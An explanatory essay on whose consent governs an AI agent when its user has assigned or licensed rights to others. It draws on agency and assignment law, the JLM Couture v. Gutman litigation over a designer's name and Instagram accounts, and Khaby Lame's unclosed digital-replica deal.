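# Whose consent governs an AI agent when its user has signed over some rights to others

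## Agency, assignment and the limits of a user's permission

An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools, accounts or messages to carry out tasks for a user, such as answering email, negotiating a fee, or filling in and sending a contract. In most cases the user's instruction is enough permission. But if the user has already sold, licensed or promised away part of what the task involves, such as a name, a voice, an account, a set of data or a piece of work, a contract gives the decision to someone else, even when the user has said yes.

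Suppose a singer asks her AI agent to license her voice for a car advert. Two years earlier, she gave a record company the exclusive right to license it for advertising. This makes the company a rights-holder, meaning a third party with a contractual right over the user's identity, data or work. Her copy of the contract is in the mailbox the agent uses, but the car maker has never heard of it. The agent could draft and send the new licence within a minute. Whether the car maker would get any rights for its money, and whether the record company could order the agent to stop, depends on two old bodies of law: agency, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, and assignment, which governs the transfer of rights.

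### How legal agency arises

American courts built the law of agency case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, periodically restates it as a set of numbered rules. The current set is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, whose main sections are reproduced in the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Courts rely heavily on the Restatement, though it is not a statute. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, Deborah DeMott, the Duke law professor who led the drafting of the third Restatement, counts seven states, including California, that have put many of the general rules into legislation. She finds that courts there often reach the same outcomes anyway.

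Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows another, the agent, that she wants him to act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and he agrees. Usually nobody has to sign anything, and what the parties call their relationship does not determine whether it is an agency. DeMott treats the principal's control and the agent's fiduciary duty as indispensable. The fiduciary duty requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything the relationship covers. A manager who books the singer's concerts is her agent. The record company is not her agent because it acts for itself, even though it makes money from her voice and she makes money from the company.

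An agent's actual authority determines what he may do. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, he reasonably believes from what the principal has shown him that "the principal wishes the agent so to act". This can include steps that nobody spelled out. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by ten in the morning for no more than $100. If the post has been unreliable lately, an agent who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service has probably stayed within his authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and may have to bear the extra $50 himself.

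Actual authority under section 2.01 depends on the principal's wishes, whether or not she owns the right in question. If the singer tells her manager to license her voice, he has actual authority to sign for her even though the record company holds the right. The legal effect of his signature is a separate question. But he must reasonably believe, when he signs, that she wants the deal. A manager who has just come across the record company's contract, and suspects that she has forgotten it, has weaker grounds for thinking that she still does. He should ring her before he signs, because an agent also has a duty, as DeMott explains, to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that matter to his work for the principal.

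Section 8.09 adds two duties. The agent must act only within the scope of his actual authority, and he must comply with all lawful instructions from the principal "and persons designated by the principal". The word "lawful" sets an outer limit. As Riedl and Desai write, "The principal's authority never supersedes the law." An order to use another person's property in a way the law lets the owner forbid is an order to infringe. An order to do what the principal merely promised not to do is harder to classify, because the promise binds her, the agent never made it, and section 8.09 has no test for such an order.

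An agent is also personally liable for his own torts, the civil wrongs for which a victim can sue without a contract. Business Law Today illustrates this rule, section 7.01, with a manager who causes a car accident while driving on company business. The injured person can sue the manager whether or not the company is also liable. According to a Saylor Academy textbook, an agent who commits a tort at the principal's direction is still liable to the victim, though he does not have to reimburse the principal. Section 7.02 narrows the rule slightly by requiring that the agent breached a duty he himself owed to the victim. For example, if a basketball player's agent negotiates a deal and carelessly forgets to tell the player about it, the would-be buyer of the player's services cannot recover from the agent for negligence, because the agent owed his duty of care to the player.

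Contract liability works differently, because an agent who signs for a principal he has named is not a party to the contract (section 6.01) and guarantees only that he has the power to bind her (section 6.10). So if the singer's manager signs the car maker's licence and she cannot provide what it promises, the car maker must seek a remedy from her. But if he goes on to produce the advert with her voice in it, and the record company holds a right enforceable against everyone, the company may have a claim against him as well as her, so he has his own reason to read her earlier contracts.

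### Software as an instrument

That reason does not apply to a program, because nobody can sue it. A comment to section 1.04, the Restatement's list of definitions, classes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, so a program can be neither principal nor agent. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, which DeMott wrote at about the time the Restatement appeared, explains that only a person can fill either role, because only a person can hold rights and owe obligations. "Person" here includes companies and governments but not machines. DeMott puts an "electronic agent" in the same class as a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott rejects the comparison with a malfunctioning program. She says its user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine has failed.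 The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, is consistent with her view, since its definition of a person leaves out electronic agents and the official commentary calls them tools of whoever uses them.

DeMott had in mind programs that transact within limits fixed in advance. An agent built on a language model picks its own steps and has no obvious limit on what it might do. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, acknowledge this but do not treat the software as a legal agent. Legal agency requires mutual assent, they argue, and software cannot assent. The law also deters human agents from misconduct with the threat of damages, lost pay and sometimes criminal penalties, none of which can deter a program. They therefore use agency law "only by analogy", to specify harms to avoid and goals for engineers to meet.

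Some scholars expect the law to change. Desai and Riedl cite a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who concluded that the law would have to recognize artificial agents as legal persons as they grew more independent. Air Canada tried a version of this argument after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount in 2022. The airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. For now, the instrument view looks stronger. It depends on whether a program can own things and owe debts, so only a change in the law of legal persons would weaken it, however capable programs become.

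It does not follow that software never has a legal agent behind it. The anonymous position paper *Agents Aren’t Agents* separates the program from the business that deploys it. Its authors imagine LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI to pitch new writers' books to hundreds of publishers. The writer there may have an agency relationship with LitAI, the business. Someone who has the coding tool Cursor update her blog has no legal agent at all, because the tool works under her own name. By the same reasoning, a singer who runs a general-purpose assistant on her own account is using a tool. A singer whose talent agency runs the assistant for her does have an agent, namely the talent agency, with all the duties and liabilities of one. (In both cases the developer's own instructions also steer the program.)

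If the singer uses an AI agent herself, the law treats the licence as one she sent, and there is no manager with a selfish reason to check who holds the rights. Riedl and Desai observe that computer scientists have a counterpart to actual authority in the objective that a programmer or user specifies, but have thought much less about loyalty or about the third parties who deal with an agent. Those third parties are sellers and other counterparties, like the car maker. The record company falls outside even that group, because it takes no part in the deal and may first learn of it when the advert airs.

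### What an assignment takes away

The record company's position comes from the law of assignment. The standard American definition, section 317(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, appears in LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Assignment of Contract Rights*. An assignment is an expressed intention to transfer a right, by which the giver's own right to performance is "extinguished in whole or in part" and the receiver acquires it. In the chapter's example, Ben clears snow from Mrs Robinson's path for $20 a snowfall. He borrows $80 from a friend and assigns the friend his earnings from the next four snowfalls. Once Mrs Robinson knows, she owes those payments to the friend, and Ben no longer has a claim to them.

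A person transfers a right only if she means to do so immediately. If she promises to transfer it later, the right stays with her until she keeps the promise. Someone who received the right as a gift is also in a weaker position than someone who paid for it, because the giver can usually take the gift back, at least until the recipient accepts it or gets written notice of it. Some rights cannot be transferred at all. A careful 65-year-old driver cannot transfer his car insurance to his 17-year-old grandson, because it matters to the insurer who the customer is. State and federal laws also regulate the assignment of future wages.

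Under Section 326 of the same Restatement, a person may assign part of a right, and that part is then treated as if it were a separate right. If Mrs Robinson owes Ben $100 and he assigns $50 of it to the friend, each man has a claim to $50. She never agreed to pay in two parts, so if she objects, neither man can normally sue her unless the other joins the case. This saves her from fighting the same dispute twice. LibreTexts gives a narrower rule, allowing partial assignment only where the debtor can perform the assigned part separately.

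Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, excerpted in Chest of Books' *Partial Assignments*, distinguishes a true partial assignment of a claim from a promise to pay someone out of the claim once the money arrives. A singer who has only promised her manager a fifth of her advertising fees as they come in, for example, still holds the whole right and can license her voice as she likes.

These rules concern rights under contracts, such as the right to collect a payment. Copyright and the right to control the commercial use of one's voice have their own statutes and cases, which differ on what an owner can transfer and in what form. But where they allow a transfer, the owner likewise loses whatever part she transfers.

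### Four things a person may have given

People say they have "signed away" a right both when they have assigned it and when they have granted an exclusive licence. If the singer assigned her advertising right, the record company owns it. If she granted an exclusive licence, she remains the owner on paper, but others may not make the uses the licence covers, and often she may not either. Drafters sometimes use "sole licence" for a version that lets the owner keep using the right. US copyright law counts an exclusive licence as a transfer of ownership, so for copyright works there is little practical difference between an assignment and an exclusive licence.

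A person who promises not to exercise a right still holds it. The singer might promise a perfume brand that she will not license her voice to its rivals. If she then licenses it to one, the rival's licence is valid and the perfume brand has a claim against her. A revocable permission restricts her even less. If she lets a fan club use her voice until she says stop, she may let anyone else do the same in the meantime.

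| What the singer gave | What she can still authorise | If her AI agent licenses the same use to the car maker |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned right | Only uses outside the part she assigned | The licence passes nothing, and the advert may infringe the company's right |
| Exclusive licence | Uses outside the licence's purpose, territory or term | The singer breaches her contract, and the advert may infringe |
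| Promise not to act | Any use | The licence works, but she breaks her promise and may owe damages |
| Revocable permission | Any use, and withdrawal of the permission | The licence works, and she normally breaks nothing |

The table distinguishes breach from infringement. Breach is breaking one's own promise, and the claim is against the person who promised. Infringement is violating someone else's right, and the claim is against whoever does it, which can include a car maker that never signed anything with the record company. An AI agent that helps its user break a promise exposes her to a claim, and if it helps her license a right she has assigned, it may expose the other party to the license as well.

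Real contracts mix all four. A single document may assign some recordings, license a name and forbid work for competitors, so finding out what the singer can still do requires reading it clause by clause. The word "exclusive" on the first page is a poor guide to what she has given up, because an exclusive licence for European radio leaves her free to grant a licence for American television.

### Nobody can give what they no longer have

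DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality, not a substitute for her. Section 3.04 applies this to legal capacity, so an individual can act through an agent only if she could do the act in person at that time. A sixteen-year-old cannot avoid the rules on minors' contracts by sending an adult to sign, because courts consider the child's capacity, not the adult's. Ownership is distinct from capacity, but the same logic applies. If the singer had assigned the advertising right and then signed the car maker's licence herself, the licence would have transferred nothing, because under section 317 her right ended when the company's began. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat quod non habet* (nobody gives what he does not have). Her manager's signature counts as hers, so it would transfer nothing either. The same is true when she acts through a program, which is only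 her instrument.

An exclusive licence has much the same effect as an assignment. The singer still owns something, but she has given up the power to permit the use that the car maker wants, so she cannot give that power to her agent.

The rule limits the instruction's effect on the right, but it does not make the instruction void for every purpose. A manager who signs with the singer's approval has bound the singer to the car maker. She will probably owe damages when she cannot deliver, and she may receive no fee. She can also be liable to the record company because, as LibreTexts explains, anyone who assigns a right for value warrants that she will not upset the assignment, unless the contract provides otherwise.

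When someone assigns the same contract right twice, the first recipient usually wins. But a later recipient who paid in good faith, didn't know of the earlier assignment and collected first can keep what he collected, and in some states whoever notifies the debtor first has priority. If the first assignment was a revocable gift, a second assignment revokes it. An agent that finds an old assignment in a mailbox therefore has good reason to treat it as a likely obstacle, but not yet as proof that the user has no right left to transfer.

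Section 2.03 protects a third party who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, but only if that belief traces back to something the principal did. The car maker would therefore have to point to some act of the record company. DeMott describes a 2006 Massachusetts case, *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, in which a man ordered scrap railcars by email. Recovery Express had issued him an address with its domain name, though he held no formal position there. His cheque for $115,757.36 bounced and the seller sued the firm. The court found that an email address alone did not give the seller reasonable grounds to think he could commit the firm to such a purchase. An email from the singer's account is even less likely to bind the record company, which did not issue the account.

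None of this makes the record company a principal of the singer's agent, human or software. The company has never asked the agent to act on its behalf, the agent has not agreed to do so, and the company has no right to control how it works. Two people can appoint one agent jointly, but only if both take part in the appointment. An interest in the outcome does not make someone a principal. In *Batzel v. Smith*, another case that DeMott discusses, a commercial sponsor gave a website operator $8,000. All the judges agreed that the sponsor was not vicariously liable for the operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no control over what the operator published.

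The record company could still gain the right to instruct the singer's agent, because section 8.09 lets a principal designate someone else to give instructions. But a clause that lets the company approve adverts is better read as a promise between the singer and the company than as a designation. Unless she passes that promise on to her agent, nobody has instructed the agent to obey the company. The contract may also appoint the company as the singer's own agent, with power to sign for her. She can ordinarily revoke that appointment unless the power secures an interest of the company's own. Even then, the appointment doesn't let the company command the other agents she uses.

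The record company can therefore forbid the use, but it cannot direct the agent. It cannot tell the agent to hand over the singer's correspondence or steer her towards advertisers the company prefers. If the company refuses the car maker, the singer's instruction to the agent does not override that refusal. If the company consents to the advert, the singer's instruction takes full effect, and the agent still works only for her.

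## A designer who signed away her name: JLM Couture v. Gutman

Hayley Paige Gutman, an American wedding dress designer, signed a real contract much like the invented singer's and spent more than three years in court over it. She joined the bridal company JLM Couture in July 2011 for a salary and extra pay tied to sales of her dresses. Justia's *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman* (2024), a copy of a later court order, reproduces the relevant clauses.

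In clause 10(a), Gutman gave JLM an exclusive worldwide licence to use "Hayley", "Paige", "Hayley Paige" and similar names on bridal goods, for the length of the contract plus two years. In clause 10(b), she assigned JLM the right to register those names as trademarks, which it would own for ever. She also agreed not to use the names "in trade or commerce" without JLM's written consent, during the contract or at any time afterwards. In clause 10(e), she promised that for five years after she left, nobody would present her to the public as the designer of competing goods. Clause 11 gave JLM her designs, her sketches and "any other works" she developed in her job.

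None of the clauses mentioned social media accounts. Gutman opened a Pinterest account in November 2011 and an Instagram account in April 2012, both under the handle @misshayleypaige, using her own email address and passwords. She posted pictures of her dog and her travels alongside JLM's gowns, a mixture JLM called the "personal glimpse". JLM printed the handle on its dress tags, and by 2019 at least two colleagues could log in to the Instagram account. The two accounts grew to 1.1 million followers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hayley Paige Settles with JLM, Regains Social Media Accounts* (2024).

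Talks about new terms failed in 2019. That November Gutman changed the Instagram password and kept JLM out. She resigned on 17 December 2020, and JLM sued her the same month. In March 2021 Judge Laura Swain, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while a case is pending. It barred Gutman from competing with JLM and from using her name commercially, and gave JLM control of the accounts.

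### The name stays sold

In January 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the ban on the name and struck down the part about the accounts. The Fashion Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Non-Compete, Name Use Ban in Hayley Paige Lawsuit* (2022) quotes Judge Michael Park, who wrote for the majority that "the plain language of the contract" ruled out Gutman's arguments. She had argued that she gave up only the use of her name as a trademark. The majority disagreed because the contract treated the name as distinct from the trademarks.

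Judge Jon Newman dissented on this point. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Another Confused Entry in the Social Media Account Ownership Jurisprudence*, he thought that stopping a person from using her own name was an "extraordinary step" and that the contract was not clear enough to justify it. The licence in clause 10(a) covered only clothing that Gutman had helped to design, and he would have read the rest of the contract with that limit in mind.

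Swain had given JLM full control of the accounts without first deciding whether JLM was likely to own them. The majority thought such control was a remedy for cases where someone has taken another's property, and that Gutman's broken promises did not justify it. Judge Gerard Lynch would have kept the order for Instagram because, in his view, it only restored the way the two sides had run the account before Gutman changed the password.

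When the case came back to her, Swain first gave both sides access until the contract ended in August 2022, because Gutman had a contractual duty to help with advertising. She then gave JLM sole control again, this time based on six factors. She asked whether the handle matched the business's name, how the profile described the account, whether the company advertised it, whether it linked to the company's other pages, what purpose it served, and whether staff helped run it.

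### Find the first owner, then look for a transfer

In *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman* (January 2024), the Second Circuit rejected the six factors. The judges saw no need for a new test and treated an account "like any other form of property". A court must first determine who owned the account when it was created. If Gutman opened the accounts with her own information and for her own use, they were hers, "no matter how the Disputed Accounts may have been used later". The court must then determine whether she ever transferred them. A company that was not the first owner must show a chain of valid transfers leading to itself.

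Letting colleagues help run an account does not transfer it. Assigning the posts does not transfer it either, because an account and its contents can have different owners. The judges worried that a looser rule would "promote transfer by surprise". For example, an influencer might lose her account by agreeing to advertise a company's goods. The judges also gave no weight to the handle, because Gutman had given up only the use of her name in trade and could still use it for a personal account.

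JLM's best basis for claiming a transfer was the phrase "any other works" in clause 11. The court read it under *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), a standard rule of interpretation that limits general words at the end of a list to things similar to those already listed. The list named designs, drawings, notes, patterns, sketches, prototypes, samples and improvements to existing works. These are all made in the course of designing a dress, JLM might sell any of them, and copyright presumably protects them. A social media account is a different kind of thing, even if it is full of sketches. If "other works" had covered everything Gutman made, the list would have had no purpose.

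The contract transferred her name to JLM but not her accounts. Clause 10(a) listed each name, and clause 10(b) barred her from using them commercially. JLM's only basis for claiming the accounts was a catch-all phrase in a clause about dress designs.

Swain applied the new test on 8 May 2024. She relied on evidence that a friend had recommended Instagram to Gutman and sent her a link, and that Gutman had connected the new account to her personal Facebook page. Gutman's first posts included the New York skyline, her living room and bridal belts she had made while working for one of JLM's competitors. Swain concluded that Gutman had opened the accounts at least partly for herself, and found no later transfer. JLM also claimed employees' "programs, spreadsheets, databases" in its staff handbook, but Swain read those words as referring to copyright works too. Instagram's terms also forbid users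 to transfer an account.

JLM had to meet a high standard for a preliminary injunction because it wanted sole control of the accounts, not merely a return to shared access. It had to show a "clear or substantial likelihood" that it would win. Swain ruled that JLM had not shown this, but the ruling did not finally decide that Gutman owned the accounts.

The judge ordered JLM to hand over the passwords, but she kept the ban on commercial use of the name and enforced the five-year promise until 17 December 2025. Gutman now had accounts with more than a million followers but could not use their handle to sell anything.

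Six days later the parties settled. According to The Fashion Law's *Hayley Paige, JLM Settle Social Media-Centric Lawsuit* (2024), Gutman paid $263,000 and received the name, the trademarks, the copyrights, the accounts and the freedom to compete. An expert in the case had valued an average post on the Instagram account at nearly $30,000, so her payment equaled the estimated value of about nine posts. But JLM was in bankruptcy by then, so the settlement payment is a poor guide to what the name was worth.

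### Is an account like a fox?

In *Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman criticized the 2024 ruling. He accepts that whoever claims a transfer should have to prove it, but he objects that the appeals judges told Swain to find the first owner without telling her how. They cited *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 case about who owned a hunted fox, and Goldman doubts that it helps with Instagram. He also thinks they dismissed useful evidence. He writes that giving colleagues the password "seems like a pretty big clue" about whose account it is, and he argues that influencers cannot really separate their personal profiles from their professional ones. He expected the ruling's vagueness to give the parties more to fight over and lead to another appeal.

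The case settled within four months, though JLM's bankruptcy may explain that better than the clarity of the law does.

Goldman's criticism of the first step is hard to answer. The appeals court wrote of accounts created for "personal use", while Swain accepted a partly personal purpose, and neither explained how much business purpose would make an account the employer's from the start. Morrison & Foerster's *Owned*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, acknowledges that the inquiry depends heavily on the facts and will often have no clear answer. It also notes that the court assumed an account is property, which earlier courts had not always been sure of.

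Still, the firm thinks the rule will help people write predictable contracts. A company that wants its designers' accounts can name the accounts in the contract and avoid the trouble JLM had with "other works", though the platform might not honour such a clause. *From Creation to Control* (2024), a note from another firm, Dechert, praises the test because it is simple and disregards what the parties did after the account was opened.

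The history of these accounts supports Dechert on that last point. In November 2019, while she alone had the Instagram password, Gutman rewrote the profile to call it a "Personal & Creative Account". After the court gave JLM control in December 2020, the company changed its category from "Public Figure" to "Clothing (Brand)". Under the six factors, either side could have cited its own edit as evidence of ownership, whereas neither could change who had opened an account in 2012.

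One of the two steps is much easier for an AI agent than the other. The agent can search a mailbox for a contract that transfers an account, but it is much less likely to find out why its user opened the account twelve years earlier.

### What the buyer of a name gets

Other designers have sold their names and kept more than Gutman did. Joseph Abboud, a menswear designer, sold his trademarks and other intellectual property to JA Apparel in 2000 for $65.5 million, according to Courthouse News' *NY Court Vacates Ruling Against Fashion Designer*. He later wanted to promote a new label, "jaz", and tell customers he designed it. A trial judge barred him from using his name to sell clothes, but the Second Circuit set that order aside in 2009 because the sale agreement was ambiguous. Tushnet (2009) explained in *Individual name defense for designer gets a boost on appeal* that Abboud did not want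 his name on the clothes or their labels, and that he could now argue he had never sold the right to use it in other ways.

Abboud largely won that argument in January 2010, when the trial court found that he had sold his trademarks but not every commercial use of his name. American trademark law lets people use a name in good faith to describe something, rather than as a brand, even when someone else owns the mark. Finnegan's *February 2010 Issue* (2010), a law firm's digest of trademark cases, reports that some of Abboud's proposed adverts passed this test. The judge barred others in which the name was more prominent.

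Trademark law would probably have left Gutman similar freedom to call herself a dress designer, but she lost it by promising in her contract not to use her name in trade at all. Newman's dissent came close to giving her the treatment Abboud received. The comparison suggests looking separately at which marks the buyer of a name received and what the seller promised not to do afterwards.

In the European Union, a buyer can also lose the mark by misleading customers with it. PMJC took over the assets of Jean-Charles de Castelbajac's insolvent fashion company, including trademarks in his name, in 2011 and 2012. (The IPKat's *Is it deceptive to use a designer’s name in a trade mark* (2025) gives the background.) He worked with PMJC until the end of 2015. In 2018 PMJC sued him for infringing the marks through his new business. He replied that PMJC should lose them because it was leading customers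 to think he still designed its clothes. A Paris appeal court partly agreed, noting that courts had twice found PMJC liable for copying his recent work, which he had never sold to it.

France's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether European law allowed this. In December 2025 the EU court ruled in *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2025) that it did. A court may revoke a mark if its owner uses it in a way that makes reasonably observant shoppers wrongly believe the designer was involved. The designer's departure alone is not enough, since such shoppers know that a designer does not personally create everything sold under his name. The judges left the decision about Castelbajac's marks to the French courts. Revocation would remove one obstacle to a designer's using his name, but it would not necessarily restore his exclusive right to it.

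### Posting under the user's own name

Suppose Gutman had used an AI agent to run her Instagram account in the week after Swain's May 2024 order. The agent could not have worked out from having the password which posts were allowed. It could safely have posted a picture of her dog, because she had never given up the private use of her name. An advert for candles signed "Hayley Paige" would have broken the order unless JLM's chief executive had agreed in writing, since the ban covered any goods or services. Reposting an old photograph of a JLM gown would have raised a separate problem, because JLM had a strong claim to the promotional pictures even though the account was Gutman's.

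It is also hard to tell when a post is commercial. In September 2021 Swain had held Gutman in contempt for six posts on a different Instagram account, and set a penalty of $5,000 for each day she failed to comply. In one video, posted in June 2021, Gutman announced that she would launch a bridal brand in August 2022, and in others she sketched dresses. Swain treated these as marketing, which the ban on competing covered, although the launch was more than a year away. An agent told to keep followers excited about next year's launch might well have written similar posts.

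For a user in Abboud's position, the layout of an advert matters as well as its wording. An agent might be free to mention him as the designer in a line of text but not to put his name across the top.

The agent also needs up-to-date information. If it had found the 2011 contract in Gutman's mailbox in June 2024 but missed the settlement, it would have refused to publish posts that she had just paid $263,000 for the right to publish. Some statutes also void particular grants of a person's voice or likeness, so a contract that still looks binding may not be.

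### When an injunction reaches the helpers

A contract binds the people who made it, but an American injunction can also bind others. Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, it binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, if they have actual notice of the order. Swain's May 2024 order used these categories. It also barred Gutman from "authorizing others to use" her name in commerce, so she could not have avoided the order by asking someone else to post the advert.

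The word "agents" in the rule means legal agents, so it does not cover a program. If Gutman's software had published a forbidden advert on her instructions, she would have broken the order herself. But a talent agency that ran the program for her would also have been bound, as her agent, once it knew of the order.

A company she had set up to run the program would also have risked being held in contempt. Holland & Knight (2021) describe a case in which a court punished PowerTek, a company that was not a party to the lawsuit, for contempt. The defendants had created PowerTek, it had the same address as one of them, and it had notice of the injunction through them.

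The position of a company that sells the same AI assistant to millions of people is less certain. JLM's lawyers could give it notice by sending it a copy of the order, but they would also have to show that it was acting in concert with Gutman. SDNY Blog reports a case in which a firm won an injunction against a rival's backlit sign and began telling shops to stop selling it. Judge Oetken clarified that his order gave the firm no power to do this, because it had shown no evidence that the shops were in active concert with the rival. If one customer misuses a general-purpose assistant, the company that sells it looks more like those shops than like PowerTek. Its position would be weaker if its staff read the order and then helped Gutman get the advert published.

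It is harder to determine whether the company has notice of an injunction when an agent processes the order while sorting a user's email and no employee reads it. That would probably not count as actual notice to the company, but if the software flagged the document and an employee opened it, the company could not easily claim that it did not know.

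## A creator whose digital replica was sold: Khaby Lame and Rich Sparkle

Khaby Lame, a Senegalese-Italian comedian who makes short silent videos, is the most followed creator on TikTok. In January 2026 he agreed to a deal in which Rich Sparkle Holdings, a small Hong Kong printing firm with shares listed in the United States, would buy Step Distinctive Limited, the company that manages his brand. The plan included a digital replica of him, a computer-made imitation that could sell goods on livestreams while he slept. It is hard to tell from outside whether a transfer happened at all, whereas the judges in Gutman's case had a signed contract and disagreed about what it meant.

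### The terms

According to Rich Sparkle's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, the price was 75 million of its own shares, valued at $13 each, or $975 million in total. Lame controlled 49% of Step Distinctive, so if the sellers divided the shares in proportion to their holdings, he would have received just under 37 million. Complex's *Khaby Lame’s $975M TikTok AI Twin Deal Raises New Red Flags* instead describes all 75 million as going to him.

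If Lame had licensed his likeness to Step Distinctive, the licence would stay with Step Distinctive after Rich Sparkle bought the company. Step Distinctive could also still hold the licence if the sale fell through.

A third company was to run the business. In Rich Sparkle Holdings' *ANPA.US Closes Acquisition of TikTok Icon Khaby Lame’s Core Company* (2026), a press release of 11 January, the firm announced that Anhui Xiaoheiyang Network Technology, a Chinese livestream-shopping business, would have "exclusive global full-chain operating rights" for 36 months. These covered livestreams, short videos, his TikTok shop, brand endorsements, adverts and the commercial development of the replica. Lame had also "authorized the use of his Face ID, Voice ID, and behavioral models" to build it. (For a comedian who doesn't speak, the model of his behaviour is probably worth more than the model of his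 voice.)

Press accounts describe the exclusivity differently. TheWrap's *TikTok’s Biggest Star Watched His $975 Million AI Deal Fizzle Out* names Rich Sparkle as the company with exclusive access to the replica, and Complex also names it as the holder of the exclusive rights. The accounts are compatible if Rich Sparkle was to receive the rights and pass them on. But an AI agent checking whose consent Lame needed for an advert would have had to consider three companies.

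Lame might even have been a large shareholder in the company that held the rights. Rich Sparkle said in the press release that it expected him to become a "controlling shareholder". Even then, his consent would not have counted as the company's, because a company acts through its directors and the people they authorize, and even a large shareholder has no general power to sign for it. If Lame had told his AI agent to approve an advert "because it's my company", the agent would still have needed approval from someone with authority at the company.

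### Was the sale completed?

In the 11 January press release, Rich Sparkle said that it had "completed the acquisition" of Step Distinctive. It announced the acquisition again four days later in *Building a Super Commercial Entity* (Rich Sparkle Holdings, 2026). By the end of the month, Fortune (2026) had reported, based on a public filing, that Lame "has sold his company".

The filings describe a sale that had not yet closed. Complex reports that under an earlier filing the agreement would become void unless the parties met or waived its conditions by 28 February, and Inc. Arabia gives the same deadline. In a filing of 31 March, Rich Sparkle still said closing depended on a due diligence investigation and stock exchange approval, according to TheWrap. The parties may have extended the deadline. The March filing is better evidence of the sale's status than the January press release, because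 the company had no obvious reason to describe a finished sale as unfinished.

TheWrap found no filing showing that the 75 million shares had been issued, and its own figures suggest that they had not. It reported a share price of $8.52 and a market value of $124 million for Rich Sparkle, which implies about 14.6 million shares. At that price, the 75 million promised shares alone would have been worth $639 million. Published market values sometimes lag behind a new issue of shares, so this is only supporting evidence.

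Rich Sparkle's share price reached $150 in the days after the announcement, then fell by more than 90%. After the fall, several large brokers, including Fidelity and Charles Schwab, blocked or restricted trading in the shares, and Lame removed the company's stock ticker from his Instagram and TikTok profiles. An investment manager and an advertising executive interviewed by TheWrap compared the affair to a pump-and-dump, in which insiders talk up a cheap share and then sell it, though the executive doubted that Lame had knowingly taken part. Neither Lame nor Rich Sparkle answered TheWrap's questions.

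In late 2026 it was still unclear whether the sale had closed. In October, Lute (2026) still called it "one of the most consequential transactions ever struck" in *The silent man who sold his face to the future*, but that description does not prove that it closed. An AI agent searching the web could have found support for either view and might have accepted whichever article it read last.

### The Holafly endorsement

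On 20 July 2026 Holafly, which sells mobile data plans to travellers, named Lame its global brand ambassador (Holafly, 2026). Anhui Xiaoheiyang alone was to handle his brand endorsements for 36 months. If that period began in January, it included this appointment.

Lame may still have broken no promise. The exclusivity may never have started, because the sale never closed. Anhui Xiaoheiyang may have approved or arranged the Holafly endorsement, or the full contract may contain an exception that the press release left out. It is also possible that Lame signed with Holafly in breach of an exclusivity clause that was in force. The public record does not show which of these is true. The endorsement is weak evidence that he was free to make it, since people sometimes sign deals they have promised not to sign.

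The failure of the share sale would not necessarily have released Lame from the 36-month cooperation either. Rich Sparkle described the two together, but the parties could have put them in separate contracts, with the cooperation starting as soon as its contract was signed. Lame's copy of what he signed would show whether they did.

### How a debtor deals with competing claims

American law has detailed rules for debtors who do not know whether the right to collect from them has changed hands. Suppose a shoe brand owes Lame $50,000 for a video he made in 2025, and he assigns that fee to Rich Sparkle without involving the brand, which may not know about the assignment. Section 338 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts protects the brand if it pays Lame before it receives notice that he has assigned the fee and that the money should go to Rich Sparkle. After that, paying Lame no longer clears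 the debt, and the brand may have to pay again.

Section 9-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that American states have adopted, has a similar rule for most business debts. Lame or Rich Sparkle must sign or otherwise authenticate the notification, which has no effect unless it reasonably identifies the rights assigned. The brand may also ask Rich Sparkle for reasonable proof of the assignment. If Rich Sparkle does not supply it in good time, the brand can clear the debt by paying Lame, even after receiving the notification.

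The January press release would not have counted as a notification, because it did not identify the shoe brand's debt and contained no instruction to pay Rich Sparkle. It also would not have been good proof of an assignment, since the company's own filing later contradicted it. If Rich Sparkle had only bought Step Distinctive's shares, there would have been no assignment to prove, and any fee owed to Step Distinctive would still have been payable to it.

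### Carrying the rule over to an AI agent

Neither section covers software that carries out a user's instructions, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. Suppose that in July 2026 Lame told an AI agent to accept Holafly's offer, and someone at Anhui Xiaoheiyang then emailed to claim exclusive rights over his endorsements. Under the debt rule, the agent would ask the sender for the signed agreement and evidence that it had taken effect. If the sender provided neither, the agent would accept the offer.

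This procedure is attractive because an unproven claim cannot stop the user's business. If a bare claim were enough to make the agent refuse, one of Holafly's competitors could have blocked the deal with a single email. Providing proof takes an honest claimant very little effort, particularly if a signed digital record eventually replaces the scanned contract.

The analogy is much weaker on ignorance. The law excuses the shoe brand because it was an outsider to the assignment, but Lame was a party to his own contracts. Since the law treats the software as his instrument, he could not defend against a claim for breach by saying that nobody had notified his AI agent. The agent should therefore ask him the question before it writes to anyone else. He could probably answer part of it at once, because he would know whether the shares had arrived.

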